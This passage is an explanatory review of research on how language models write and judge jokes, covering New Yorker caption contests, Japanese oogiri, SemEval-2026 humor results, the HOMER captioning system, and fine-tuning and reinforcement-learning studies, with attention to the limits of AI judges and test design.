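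The HumorRank check has the same weakness. It found no significant difference between the judge and the students, but with only 90 pairs, it could have missed even a fairly large one.

An AI judge could also agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still produce the wrong ranking. Individual people's biases tend to cancel out over many votes, but an AI judge's errors may all go in the same direction, for example toward short jokes, and add up over a tournament. GPT-5's Elo rating of 1307.5 has a margin of about 18 points, which reflects how much the rating might change with a different sample of Llama's verdicts, but not how much a consistent bias in those verdicts might have shifted it.

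A more demanding test would compare two full rankings based on the same jokes, one from human votes and one from an AI judge. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) released the evaluation data for *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, which makes this possible. In that human-judged contest, a simple Gemini 2.5 Flash baseline tied for first place in every subtask, and most of the more elaborate systems couldn't be clearly separated from it. In HumorRank, with Llama as the judge, 32 of the 36 pairs of models differed significantly. The two contests ranked different systems, so Llama's set may just have been easier to separate. Using Llama to judge the SemEval entries would show whether its ranking also has clear winners where the human votes had none.

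## Writing jokes compared with judging them

Llama 3.3 70B was one of the two judges in Ajayi and Mitra's joke-writing tournament, and its own jokes finished eighth out of nine. That ranking alone is no reason to distrust its verdicts, since the editors of *The New Yorker* pick caption contest finalists every week without writing the captions. A model could also do well on every matching, ranking and explanation test and still write poor jokes, because those tests all use jokes that somebody else wrote.

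### Why a good judge may be a poor writer

A judge only has to notice that one caption is better than another, while a writer has to find a good one. Thousands of lines would suit the cartoon of the oversized coffee mugs, but few of them are funny. The first ones that come to mind have usually occurred to many other people too, which is why the contest received 100 versions of "tastes like chicken" for one cartoon.

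Language models may be especially prone to obvious jokes, because their basic training rewards them for predicting likely words. In *On the Wings of Imagination*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that GPT-4o and an earlier joke-writing method both captioned the mug cartoon with jokes about office workers and caffeine, and neither used the size of the mugs. Stale jokes also tend to lose. When Ajayi and Mitra had an AI judge label the features of jokes it had compared, it marked 65% of the losing jokes as clichéd.

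A model could also be good at writing jokes but bad at judging them. It might have learned the form of a good joke from the many in its training data, and so write a funny one fairly often, without being able to tell which of its jokes are funny.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

A model that judges jokes better than it writes them could write many drafts and submit only the best. Suppose, for illustration, that each draft independently has a 10% chance of being funny. If the model wrote ten drafts and judged them perfectly, its chance of submitting a funny joke would rise from 10% to 65%, which is the chance that at least one of the ten is funny (1 − 0.9^10).

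Real judges make mistakes. Suppose a fairly good judge approves 80% of the funny drafts and 20% of the unfunny ones, then submits one of the approved drafts at random. If 10 out of 100 drafts are funny, it would approve 8 of those and 18 of the 90 unfunny ones, so only 8 of the 26 approved drafts (31%) would be funny. A judge that prefers unfunny drafts might approve 10% of the funny ones and 20% of the unfunny ones. If a judge approves nothing, it submits any draft at random.

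| Judge (invented example) | Funny submissions with 1 draft | With 10 drafts | With 50 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| Fairly good | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Picks at random | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Prefers duds | 10% | 6% | 5% |

The fairly good judge triples the share of funny submissions, but nearly all of that gain comes from the first ten drafts. After that, only a better judge or a better writer would help. With the judge that prefers unfunny drafts, the model would do better to submit its first draft.

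The drafts also have to differ from one another, because even a perfect judge can't improve the result by choosing among ten copies of the same joke. In 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, and more than 90% were repeats of the same 25, according to *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*.

The lmfaoooo team designed its own contest entry to generate varied jokes and select the best one. For each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 listed associations, expanded and refined them, and combined them into a total of 50 jokes. The team used a sampling method that favors less probable outputs, and removed near-duplicates. A language model then compared the remaining jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline. A small statistical model trained on people's votes used those comparisons to predict which joke people would like best.

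The team argues that the bottleneck is now selecting jokes rather than writing them. The contest results offer only limited support for this. Its entry ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish, but Castro and colleagues found that the simple Gemini 2.5 Flash baseline tied for first in all three languages. The MWAHAHA results page gives systems the same rank when the votes can't reliably separate them.

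Choosing from 50 drafts should have given the lmfaoooo entry a clear lead over the baseline. The program that picked the draft was trained on votes from Humor Arena, a joke-comparison website. It predicted 77% of those votes correctly, but only 61% in each of two other datasets. If it was also right on 61% of pairs in the contest, and both its scores and the voters' opinions followed bell curves, its pick should beat a randomly chosen draft about 71% of the time, or by about 155 Elo points. The entry's English rating was 1041, with a 95% interval of 1009 to 1064, so a lead that large would have been obvious.

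Gemini 2.5 Flash may have written better first drafts than the other three models, or the program may have been a poor match for the contest voters' taste. The team had hoped to adjust the program to that taste using votes from a trial round, but the way the contest ran made this impossible.

### Model captions against contest entries

Zhang and colleagues tested caption writing in 2024 by comparing models with human entrants of known rank. They set aside 91 contests and had each model write ten captions per cartoon. They compared each set of ten with four sets of human captions, from ranks 1–10, ranks 200–209, ranks 1000–1009 and the middle of the ranking. GPT-4 Turbo judged which set was funnier overall, because it had been more accurate at comparing groups of captions than single pairs.

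The table shows how often each model's set won.

| Writer | Against ranks 1–10 | Against ranks 200–209 | Against ranks 1000–1009 | Against the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 54.4% | 70.9% | 81.9% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 69.2% | 79.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.5% | 52.8% | 62.1% | 76.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0% | 8.8% | 11.5% | 25.8% |
| Mistral 7B, best of several drafts | 6.6% | 16.5% | 21.4% | 35.7% |

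By this measure, Claude 3 Opus's captions were about as good as the ten best of roughly 6,000 entries. But six crowd workers preferred Claude's captions to the top ten only 34% of the time. A former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* preferred them 1.6% of the time, which would be one or two cartoons if he judged all 91.

Crowd workers picked the top ten captions over Claude's 66% of the time. In a separate check, crowd workers picked the top ten over ranks 1000–1009 less than 60% of the time, so they barely noticed a difference of a thousand places. If the two figures are comparable, the workers liked Claude's captions less than the ones ranked around 1000. GPT-4 Turbo rated Claude's captions well above those.

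The editor was far more accurate, choosing the higher-ranked group 94% of the time in the same check. But he was judging the captions' wording as well as their humor. He called the human ones "better phrased and more concise even independent from being funny," and said AI captions were too wordy.

Zhang and colleagues print example captions for only one contest, whose cartoon apparently shows aliens at a shopping mall. In the winning human caption, an alien asks whether death rays would count as electronics or sporting goods. In Claude's, an alien wants to go to the food court first for some "Jupiter fries". Claude's caption is a word shorter, so wordiness doesn't explain why it is weaker. It is weaker because it only adds a planet's name to a mall snack, while the winning caption raises a question that only an armed alien shopper would have.

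The models also repeated their ideas. On a measure of how much the captions for one cartoon differ in meaning, the top ten human captions scored 0.75, Claude's 0.68 and GPT-4o's 0.58. GPT-4o's wording was as varied as people's, so it was apparently making similar jokes in different words. The comparison favors the humans, though, because a set of contest entries usually comes from several people, and ten captions by one person might overlap as much as the models' did.

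In the last row of the table, a program trained on the contest's ratings chose the best of several Mistral drafts. This selection nearly doubled Mistral's win rate against ranks 1000–1009, but it didn't help when GPT-4o picked the funniest caption from each set and compared only those two. Against the same ranks, Mistral won 3.9% of these comparisons without selection and 3.3% with it, only a few of the 91 cartoons in either case. The program could apparently reject bad captions, but either it couldn't recognize an outstanding one or Mistral never wrote any.

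### Writing and judging by the same models

Few studies test both writing and judging jokes in the same models. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* tested both with oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give comic replies to a prompt. One reply to the prompt "A taxi driver who has awakened" is "I can make this traffic jam 'disappear.' Should I?"

The researchers chose 200 prompts, half of them text and half images, from two websites where players vote on replies. For each prompt, they took the human replies with the most votes, an average number and the fewest. They added an irrelevant reply, which had been top-voted for a different prompt, and one comic reply each from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 also wrote a deliberately serious reply.

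Four native Japanese speakers rated each reply from 0 to 4 on novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence, empathy and overall funniness. No rater saw two replies to the same prompt. The three models then rated the replies on the same scales.

The table shows the average ratings for overall funniness.

| Reply | Rated by people | Rated by GPT-4.1 | Rated by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rated by Claude Sonnet 4 |
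|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Human, written for another prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4.1, serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

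#### The models as writers

People rated all three models' replies higher than the least popular human replies but lower than the average ones. Gemini's replies scored within 0.11 points of the average human ones. That is a respectable result, because the human replies came from people who play the game for fun.

All three models' replies were well behind the best human replies, but each model got only one attempt at each prompt. The top human reply had beaten at least nine others, and at least 99 on one of the two websites.

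The researchers attribute the models' weakness mainly to a lack of empathy. They use "empathy" to mean how easily a reader can relate to the situation and feelings in a reply. One prompt is to tear up a coupon and say one line. A popular human reply was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" Raters gave it 3.00 for empathy, and they gave 1.25 to GPT-4.1's reply, "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?"

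Across all the prompts, Gemini trailed the best human replies most on funniness and next most on empathy. Empathy was also the quality that correlated most closely with people's funniness ratings. But raters scored all six qualities together, so a reply that made them laugh may have seemed more relatable for that reason. Gemini's average for empathy (2.05) was also almost the same as that of the average human replies (2.10). Being relatable may help a joke, but it isn't enough, since GPT-4.1's serious replies scored 2.02 for empathy and weren't funny at all.

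#### The models as judges

The models' funniness ratings correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.27 for Claude, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini, partly because the models gave nearly everything high ratings. People rated the most popular human replies more than twice as funny as the least popular ones, but the models gave both groups nearly the same scores.

The irrelevant replies show the problem most clearly. People gave them the lowest average score, 0.68, but Gemini rated them about as funny as the average human replies. These replies had won votes as jokes under other prompts, so a judge that ignored the prompt might well rate them highly. GPT-4.1 gave them 2.62 for relevance, compared with 0.94 from people. It may have been inventing connections, as models did when they found second meanings in broken puns.

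GPT-4.1 and Claude rated all three models' replies above the best human replies, and Gemini rated its own about the same as the best human ones. GPT-4.1 rated the AI-written replies more than a point higher than people did, although its average rating for the best human replies was close to people's.

However, every AI judge, including Claude, ranked the three AI writers in the same order as people did, with Gemini first and Claude last. Three writers are too few to be sure, but an AI judge may be of some use for comparing AI writers with one another, even if it is badly wrong about how they compare with humans.

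Gemini was the best writer of the three but had the lowest correlation with people as a judge, and Claude was the reverse. Three models are too few to show that good writers make bad judges, because their two rankings would be exactly opposite one time in six even if writing and judging were unrelated. The judges' order also depends on the measure. When they ranked the human replies by popularity, Claude was right 54.1% of the time, Gemini 51.9% and GPT-4.1 50.9%. If these percentages count pairs of replies, as seems likely, all three were close to guessing.

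### Writing a caption in steps

Shang and colleagues built HOMER, a system that writes cartoon captions in three steps, each performed by a language model. The first step describes the cartoon and identifies what conflicts in it, such as normal and gigantic coffee cups. The second follows associations, in this example from coffee to milk to a cow, and adds words from related jokes in a database of 335,570. The third turns this material into a caption. For the coffee cup cartoon, HOMER wrote "HR says we can expense a cow now."

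"Can you please pass the cow?" is a good line, but it had been public for years. Shang and colleagues kept cartoon captions out of their joke database, but that couldn't remove what the underlying model had already learned in training, so the chain from coffee to cow could be new or memorized.

GPT-5 judged HOMER's captions against human captions from ranks 1–10. With GPT-4o as the writer, HOMER won 66% of comparisons. GPT-4o won only 20% when it had just the image. Adding a description of the scene raised this to 51%, adding the conflicts raised it to 57%, and adding the associations raised it to the full 66%. With Qwen-VL, a much smaller model, the full system won only 24%, so the steps don't make up for a weak writer.

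Shang and colleagues also report that at least one of five HOMER captions beat the human caption 89% of the time. This comparison favors the model, which gets five tries while the human gets one. If all six captions were equally good on average and the judge ranked them consistently, the human caption would come first one time in six, so a model exactly as funny as the human would score 83%. GPT-4o scored 80% with only a prompt to reason step by step.

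People also rated HOMER's captions, but only against those of six other AI methods. Twenty raters scored the captions from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately funny" and 4 meant "funny". HOMER averaged 3.54 on cartoons from one dataset and 3.31 on those from another, while the next best methods averaged 3.16 and 2.56. A passage in the appendix gives 12 raters and averages of 3.51 and 3.38, figures that probably come from an earlier version of the study.

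HOMER probably writes funnier captions than the other methods, but these ratings can't show how it would do against a contest winner. They also cast some doubt on GPT-5 as a judge. People ranked a method called LoL second of the seven on the first dataset, but LoL came sixth in GPT-5's comparisons with the top ten human captions when GPT-4o wrote its captions.

### Why the comparisons disagree

How well AI-written jokes do depends heavily on which human jokes they are compared with. GPT-4 Turbo judged Claude 3 Opus's captions to be about level with the top ten human captions, but better than the median ones 88% of the time. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* cites a 2024 blind test by Tikhonov and Shtykovskiy in which carefully prompted models wrote jokes of similar quality to human ones. That result could easily hold for ordinary jokes without extending to contest winners. The caption and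 oogiri studies took their human jokes from contestants and website users, so they don't show how models compare with professional comedians.

The best human jokes have also been through a selection process that most AI jokes haven't. A caption contest in effect produces 6,000 drafts and uses hundreds of thousands of ratings to choose among them. If the funniness of the entries follows a bell curve, the top ten are about three standard deviations above the average. A model that wrote as well as the average entrant would lose to them almost every time if the judge was accurate. Giving the model five tries against one human caption unfairly favors the model. A fair test would give both sides the same number of drafts and the same way of choosing among them.

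Audiences also differ in what they find funny. The lmfaoooo team trained a program on Reddit users' votes and tested it on votes from Humor Arena, where it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. A joke writer who pleased Reddit might do no better than average on Humor Arena.

In all of these studies, AI jokes beat top-ranked human jokes only when another language model was the judge. The oogiri ratings are a good reason not to trust those wins, because the AI judges preferred AI-written replies that people rated below average.

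*Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor* (Landymore, 2026), a news story from October 2026, draws on a *New York Magazine* interview with Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Coxon recalled that when he joined, colleagues had a version of Claude on the company's chat system that they had trained for humor. They told him they had "solved" humor, and he told them they clearly hadn't. The story includes no test results or sample jokes, so it is evidence only that some of the staff disagreed.

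The latest human-rated results appear to come from the 2026 SemEval contest, whose baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025. No one seems to have published human ratings of jokes by the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be funnier than any model tested so far.

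## How prompting and training raise a score, and what carries over

When a model picks the less popular of two captions, it may have misread the drawing, missed the joke, or misjudged what readers of *The New Yorker* like. The score alone doesn't show which, but a researcher can find out by fixing one problem at a time and measuring how much the score rises.

### Descriptions, explanations and personas

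Zhou and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in 2025. In the table, wide pairs come from ranks 1–10 and 1000–1009, and close pairs from ranks 30–39 and 300–309.

| What the researchers changed | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the cartoon descriptions | Wide | 70% | 73% |
| Added explanations by GPT-4o | Wide | 73% | 71% |
| Added explanations by o1-preview | Wide | 73% | 76% |
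| Added the best of nine personas | Wide | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| Fine-tuned on 5,580 pairs | Wide | 67.3% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuned on 5,580 pairs | Close | 53.9% | 63.2% |

Fine-tuning raised the score by 15 points to 82.4%, measured on about 1,000 test pairs of each kind. That is only six points above the best persona score, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the persona test used only 200 pairs, which seem to have been easier.

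Misread drawings can't explain many of GPT-4o's errors, because correcting the descriptions raised its score by only three points, and by 1.1 points after fine-tuning.

The explanations were meant to help models understand jokes they would otherwise miss. Their effect on the prompted model is uncertain, because GPT-4o also had o1-preview's explanations in the persona test, where it scored 73.5% without a persona rather than 76%. There is better evidence from the fine-tuned model, which scored 3.0 points higher on wide pairs and 3.5 points higher on close pairs with explanations, so they probably help a little.

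When Zhou and colleagues asked for an explanation of each caption, they described every caption as the winning one, including those ranked around 1000. GPT-4o then had to choose between two captions that each came with an explanation of why it was funny. The explanations might have helped more if they had been less favorable.

Telling GPT-4o to be Bob Mankoff did not change its score of 73.5%. The best persona was a female lawyer for GPT-4o, a male lawyer for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a sociologist and psychologist for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All nine personas lowered o3-mini's score, from 70% to between 58% and 67%. Each score has a chance error of about three points, so there is little sign that any persona helped a model match the voters' taste.

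### What fine-tuning on votes teaches

Fine-tuning without explanations brought GPT-4o to 79.4% on wide pairs, 12 points above the prompted model, which had explanations. At least four-fifths of the 15-point gain therefore came from the training.

The training examples showed which caption had ranked higher but gave no reasons. They came from 279 cartoons, and the test used 100 others, so the model couldn't have succeeded by memorizing winners. It must have learned something that applies across cartoons, most likely the voters' taste. Taste learned this way may not carry over well elsewhere, as the lmfaoooo team found with its Reddit-trained program.

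Still, the model probably learned less about taste than the 12-point gain suggests, because training may also have removed a position bias. Suppose GPT-4o had chosen the first caption on 30% of pairs, regardless of what the captions said, and been right on 75% of the rest. It would have scored 67.5%. Losing that habit would have raised its score to 75% even if it had learned nothing about the voters.

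Surface cues could also have helped the model. Zhou and colleagues paired captions at random within each range of ranks, whereas Hessel and colleagues matched theirs for length and punctuation. If top captions tend to be shorter, the model could have learned to prefer short ones. Voters may like brevity, so this would partly count as learning their taste, but it wouldn't require understanding a joke. Training another copy of GPT-4o on the captions alone would show how much of the gain depends on the cartoons.

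### Life stories in place of personas

A persona like "female lawyer" provides little information about what someone finds funny. The platform described in *Anamnesis* instead draws on a pool of about 35,000 backstories. These are life histories of several paragraphs that language models wrote in response to questions from an interview project.

In the July 2026 test, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged captions from 49 contests, making 20 choices per contest. The majority of its choices matched the crowd's in 25 contests (51.0%) with short demographic descriptions and in 29 (59.2%) with backstories. This difference of four contests could easily be due to chance.

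Counting individual choices gives a more sensitive measure. The share that went to the crowd's favorite rose from 52.0% with short descriptions to 59.8% with backstories (95% interval for the gain: 3.2 to 12.8 points), so backstories probably worked better. But the comparison has no run without a persona, and o3-mini's results show that a short persona can make a model worse, so some of the gain may come from avoiding that harm.

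The invented people also may not resemble the contest's voters. A stronger test would compare backstories of regular *New Yorker* readers with those of people who never read it. If both helped equally, knowledge of the audience couldn't explain the improvement.

### Teaching a model to reason like a captionist

Vural and colleagues tried to teach models the reasoning behind a choice as well as the choice itself. Their method, Incongruity-Resolution Supervision, is named after the theory of humor. They applied it to versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

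The first stage trained the model to predict how text continues, using about 4.8 million words. Nearly half came from a podcast about the caption contest. The rest included panel discussions, commentaries on winning captions, material from Mankoff's books, and general web text, included to keep the model from becoming too specialized.

In the second stage, the model learned to imitate 5,163 worked examples of reasoning about captions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the examples from human descriptions of the cartoons, and GPT-4o then changed phrases such as "the description says" to "when I look at the cartoon".

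In some of these examples, DeepSeek-R1 is probably justifying an answer it was given, because the prompt has an optional line that tells it which caption to support. Vural and colleagues write that they rarely had to adjust the prompt to get the right answer. But in their tests DeepSeek-R1 picked the preferred caption in only 64.7% of ranking pairs, so about a third of the ranking examples presumably needed a hint, another attempt or a human correction.

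One example compares two captions for the cartoon of a giant amoeba on an airplane: a pun on viral marketing, and "This guy's wife lets him drink on the plane!" The reasoning for preferring the second is that it is more immediate, while the pun is clever but abstract. Much the same observations could have supported the pun if voters had preferred it.

The third stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The model wrote three answers to each question, and each earned a reward:

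R = 0.4·R_a + 0.2·R_f + 0.2·R_p + 0.2·R_s

- **R_a (accuracy)** is 1 if the model chose the right caption and 0 otherwise.
- **R_f (format)** rewards putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places.
- **R_p (perception)** depends on how many of up to ten listed facts about the drawing the reasoning mentions.
- **R_s (style)** depends on five checks, for everyday phrasing, punctuation, wordplay, metaphor and a punchline at the end.

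The last two terms, perception and style, count only when the chosen caption is right. If both are measured as shares of their maximum, a correct, properly formatted answer that mentions nine of ten facts and passes four of five style checks scores 0.94. A correct, properly formatted answer that scores zero on perception and style gets 0.60, and a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.20. Training compares each answer with the average of its group, which is 0.58 for these three, so it would strongly encourage the first, barely affect the second and discourage the third.

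### Which stage did the work

Vural and colleagues tested the stages separately on the smallest model.

| Training of the 7B model | Matching | Ranking | Wide pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 55.1% | 50.6% | 48.0% |
| Reading only | 41.0% | 51.7% | 50.3% | 51.4% |
| Reasoning examples only | 47.0% | 56.9% | 49.7% | 50.9% |
| Reading and reasoning examples | 49.0% | 56.9% | 54.6% | 49.1% |
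| Reinforcement learning only | 56.7% | 59.0% | 54.9% | 49.1% |
| Reading and reinforcement learning | 46.0% | 52.0% | 49.4% | 50.3% |
| Reasoning examples and reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 44.9% |
| All three | 59.7% | 64.4% | 56.3% | 53.1% |

They call the reasoning examples the main source of improvement, but reinforcement learning improved matching much more. On its own, it added 14 points, compared with about four for the reasoning examples and 17 for the full method. On ranking, the full method added nine points, and no single stage added more than four.

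Simple rewards accounted for most of the gain on matching too. When the third stage rewarded only accuracy and format, the model scored 60.7%, a point higher than with all four rewards. The perception and style rewards mattered mainly for ranking, where adding them raised the score from 58.0% to 64.4%.

The style reward can't have contributed much, because the judge scores a caption that the model picked rather than wrote. All correct answers to a question pick the same caption, so they should get the same style score. Giving every correct answer the same bonus has almost no effect, since training rescales the rewards within each group. Consistent with this, adding the style reward alone to the accuracy and format rewards moved ranking from 58.0% to 58.4%.

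The choice of weights may have inflated the final score. Vural and colleagues compared five sets of weights, apparently on the test questions, and kept the one that did best on ranking. A version that gave accuracy, perception and style equal weight scored 59.7%. Each of these scores has a chance error of about 2.5 points, so the highest of the five would tend to be high partly by chance.

A right answer after this training also doesn't guarantee that the model understood the joke. In one cartoon, two cowboys in a desert find a wrecked espresso machine, and the better caption is "Grounds still warm..." The line parodies the tracker in a Western who feels the ashes of a campfire to judge how recently someone left. Before reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning linked the warm grounds to a recent crash, which is close to the joke, but the model chose the other caption. Afterward it chose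 correctly, but its stated reason was that the line was "mirroring desert heat".

### A record on one ranking test

The full method worked better on larger models, at least on two of the four tests.

| Model | Matching | Ranking | Wide pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, no contest training | 56.0% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| Trained 7B | 59.7% | 64.4% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| Trained 32B | 62.7% | 68.1% | 62.9% | 53.1% |
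| Trained 72B | 69.3% | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| o3, no added training | 83.3% | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |

The trained 72B model scored 76.1% on the standard ranking test, far above o3, and the gap is too large to be luck. But o3 was ahead by more than six points on wide pairs, and the trained model scored at chance on close pairs.

All three ranking tests involve picking the funnier of two captions, but the 72B model gained 20 points on the standard test, nine on wide pairs and less than one on close pairs. The standard test is built the same way as the training pairs, and most of its better captions are editors' finalists, so the model could learn how a finalist tends to read. Without the cartoons, T5-11B averaged about 63% when its scores were weighted to match the mix of items in Hessel and colleagues' data. With the cartoons, o3 scored the same, and the trained 72B model scored 13 points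 higher. Some of the difference may come from understanding the jokes, but a model much larger than T5-11B could also pick up subtler habits of wording.

The comparison with Zhou and colleagues also suggests that training mainly improves a model's judgment of the kind of pair it trained on. Their training pairs came from the same ranges of ranks as their test pairs, and GPT-4o gained 15 points on wide pairs and nine on close ones. The two studies started from different models, which could explain part of the contrast.

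The trained model's ability to interpret drawings seems to limit its performance at matching. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the model's errors by cause and attributed 81 of 92 matching errors to misreading the drawing. On close pairs, it attributed only 19 of 172 errors to misreading the drawing and 73 to misunderstanding the humor. The figure of 73 is less reliable, because a wrong pick on a close pair may just reflect a difference in taste.

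Vural and colleagues published the work in conference proceedings in October 2026, and press coverage followed in December. The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026) quoted the model's 76.1% beside 65.6% for nonexpert people, without mentioning the harder pairs. It also described the model as predicting "the winning caption," although it only had to choose between two. Antipov (2026), in *Смешной мем или кринж — ИИ знает лучше вас*, a Russian news story, went further, with the headline claim that a sense of humor is no longer a privilege of humans.

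The figures are accurate, though the human figure comes from the small study of graduate students. The model also beat the students on wide pairs, by 62.6% to 54.7%. On close pairs, neither the model nor the students did reliably better than chance.

### Does the training carry over to other humor tests?

To check whether the model had learned anything beyond the caption contest, Vural and colleagues gave the 7B version two unfamiliar tests. One was YesBut, Hu and colleagues' set of two-panel comics, with 1,044 questions about the comics' underlying messages and 1,044 about their titles. The other was the humor portion of DeepEval, a test of the deeper meaning of images.

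| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| YesBut, message | 43.2% | 74.9% |
| YesBut, title | 29.1% | 63.3% |
| DeepEval, deeper meaning | 10.3% | 54.4% |
| DeepEval, description | 24.1% | 100% |
| DeepEval, title | 34.5% | 63.2% |

The DeepEval results come from only 29 images. The scores before training correspond to 3, 7 and 10 correct answers, but no whole number of correct answers out of 29 gives 54.4% or 63.2%. Vural and colleagues say they ran each model once, so these figures shouldn't be averages over several runs. Until someone explains them, the DeepEval results are weak evidence.

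YesBut has enough questions that gains of more than 30 points can't be luck. But they are surprisingly large, since the same training raised the model's score by only 17 points on caption matching and nine on ranking, the tasks it was trained on. Training rarely helps more with a new task than with one the model was trained on, unless the model had been failing the new task for some easily corrected reason.

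Practice with the answer format could explain some of the model's gain on YesBut. During reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for putting its answer where a program could find it. If the untrained model often answered YesBut questions in the wrong form, or picked an option without comparing it with the others, general practice at multiple-choice questions would have raised its score. The model may also have become better at spotting contradictions in drawings, which the method aims to teach and YesBut comics depend on. The published comparison can't separate these explanations because it includes only the untrained model and the full method. Testing the version trained with only the accuracy and format rewards would help separate them.

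Vural and colleagues also report that the trained models can write plausible captions, a task they weren't trained on. The evidence for this is examples rather than ratings, so it doesn't show whether anyone finds the captions funnier.

### Word games as humor training

*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* describes a cleaner way to look for a general ability. In May 2026, its researchers trained three small Qwen3 models on Codenames, a word-association game with no jokes, cartoons or votes. One player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words on a board and away from the others. For example, "platform" could link the words "chair", "altar" and "stage".

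The link to humor is plausible, since getting from a cup of coffee to a cow also takes a chain of associations. The game has the further advantage that a program can score it without asking anyone's opinion. The reward was

share of target words guessed − share of wrong words guessed − share of guesses not on the board

If the partner found three of the four targets and picked one of the four wrong words, the reward was 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Training covered both giving clues and guessing, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the partner when the models gave clues.

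After training on 3,680 examples, all three models did slightly better on the caption tests, which used written descriptions of the cartoons. An AI judge rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Model | Matching before | Matching after | Explanation before | Explanation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.6% | 43.3% | 2.09 | 2.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 53.9% | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 59.6% | 2.78 | 2.85 |

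The gains for the smallest and largest models are about large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, while the middle model hardly changed at matching. The paper lists caption ranking among its tests but reports no ranking scores. Those scores would have been useful because the training contained nothing about the voters' taste. If ranking had improved as much as matching, then models' weakness at ranking could not be due entirely to not knowing that taste.

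The 8B model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, including story writing and finding unusual uses for tools, but most of the gains were small. On a test where the model must name one word linked to three others, its score rose from 34.3% to 35.1%, a gain of two correct answers out of 271.

After training, the model got worse at the test most like Codenames, the *New York Times* puzzle Connections, in which a player sorts 16 words into four groups. The share of puzzles it solved fell from 50.8% to 47.2%. It also reasoned for much longer and more often broke the rule that each word belongs to one group. With extended reasoning switched off, its scores before and after training were identical.

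Longer reasoning could also account for some of the gains. All three models wrote longer responses after training, and the smallest model's were nearly two and a half times as long. The two smaller models also improved on most of the mathematics and science tests. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit may have come from the reasoning format or from reinforcement learning in general, since they didn't train a comparison model on a task other than word association.

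### How to tell a general ability from practice

Training can raise a humor score by improving a model's understanding of humor, its handling of a question format, or its knowledge of one audience. Each kind of improvement should produce a different pattern of scores on tests the model wasn't trained for.

| What the training improved | Same format, other kinds of humor | Explaining jokes in its own words | Same format, no humor |
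|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of humor | Higher | Higher | Little change |
| Handling of the format | Higher | Little change | Higher |
| Knowledge of the voters' taste | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The YesBut results belong in the first column of scores, which would rise whether a model got better at understanding humor or at handling the format. The other two columns would show which had improved. A model that had learned about humor should also explain puns better and reject more broken ones, but improve less at multiple-choice questions about ordinary photographs.

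Models trained to reason about mathematics and code also got better at explaining cartoons, so a higher explanation score alone wouldn't show that a model trained on captions had learned something general about humor. The experiment also needs a control copy of the model that gets the same amount of reinforcement learning, in the same format, on pictures that aren't funny. If the copy trained on captions improved more than the control at explaining unfamiliar jokes, the extra gain would be good evidence of general learning about humor.

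Neither Vural and colleagues nor *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* includes that comparison. Running it should take little compute, since the reinforcement learning for the 7B caption model took about a day and a half on four GPUs.
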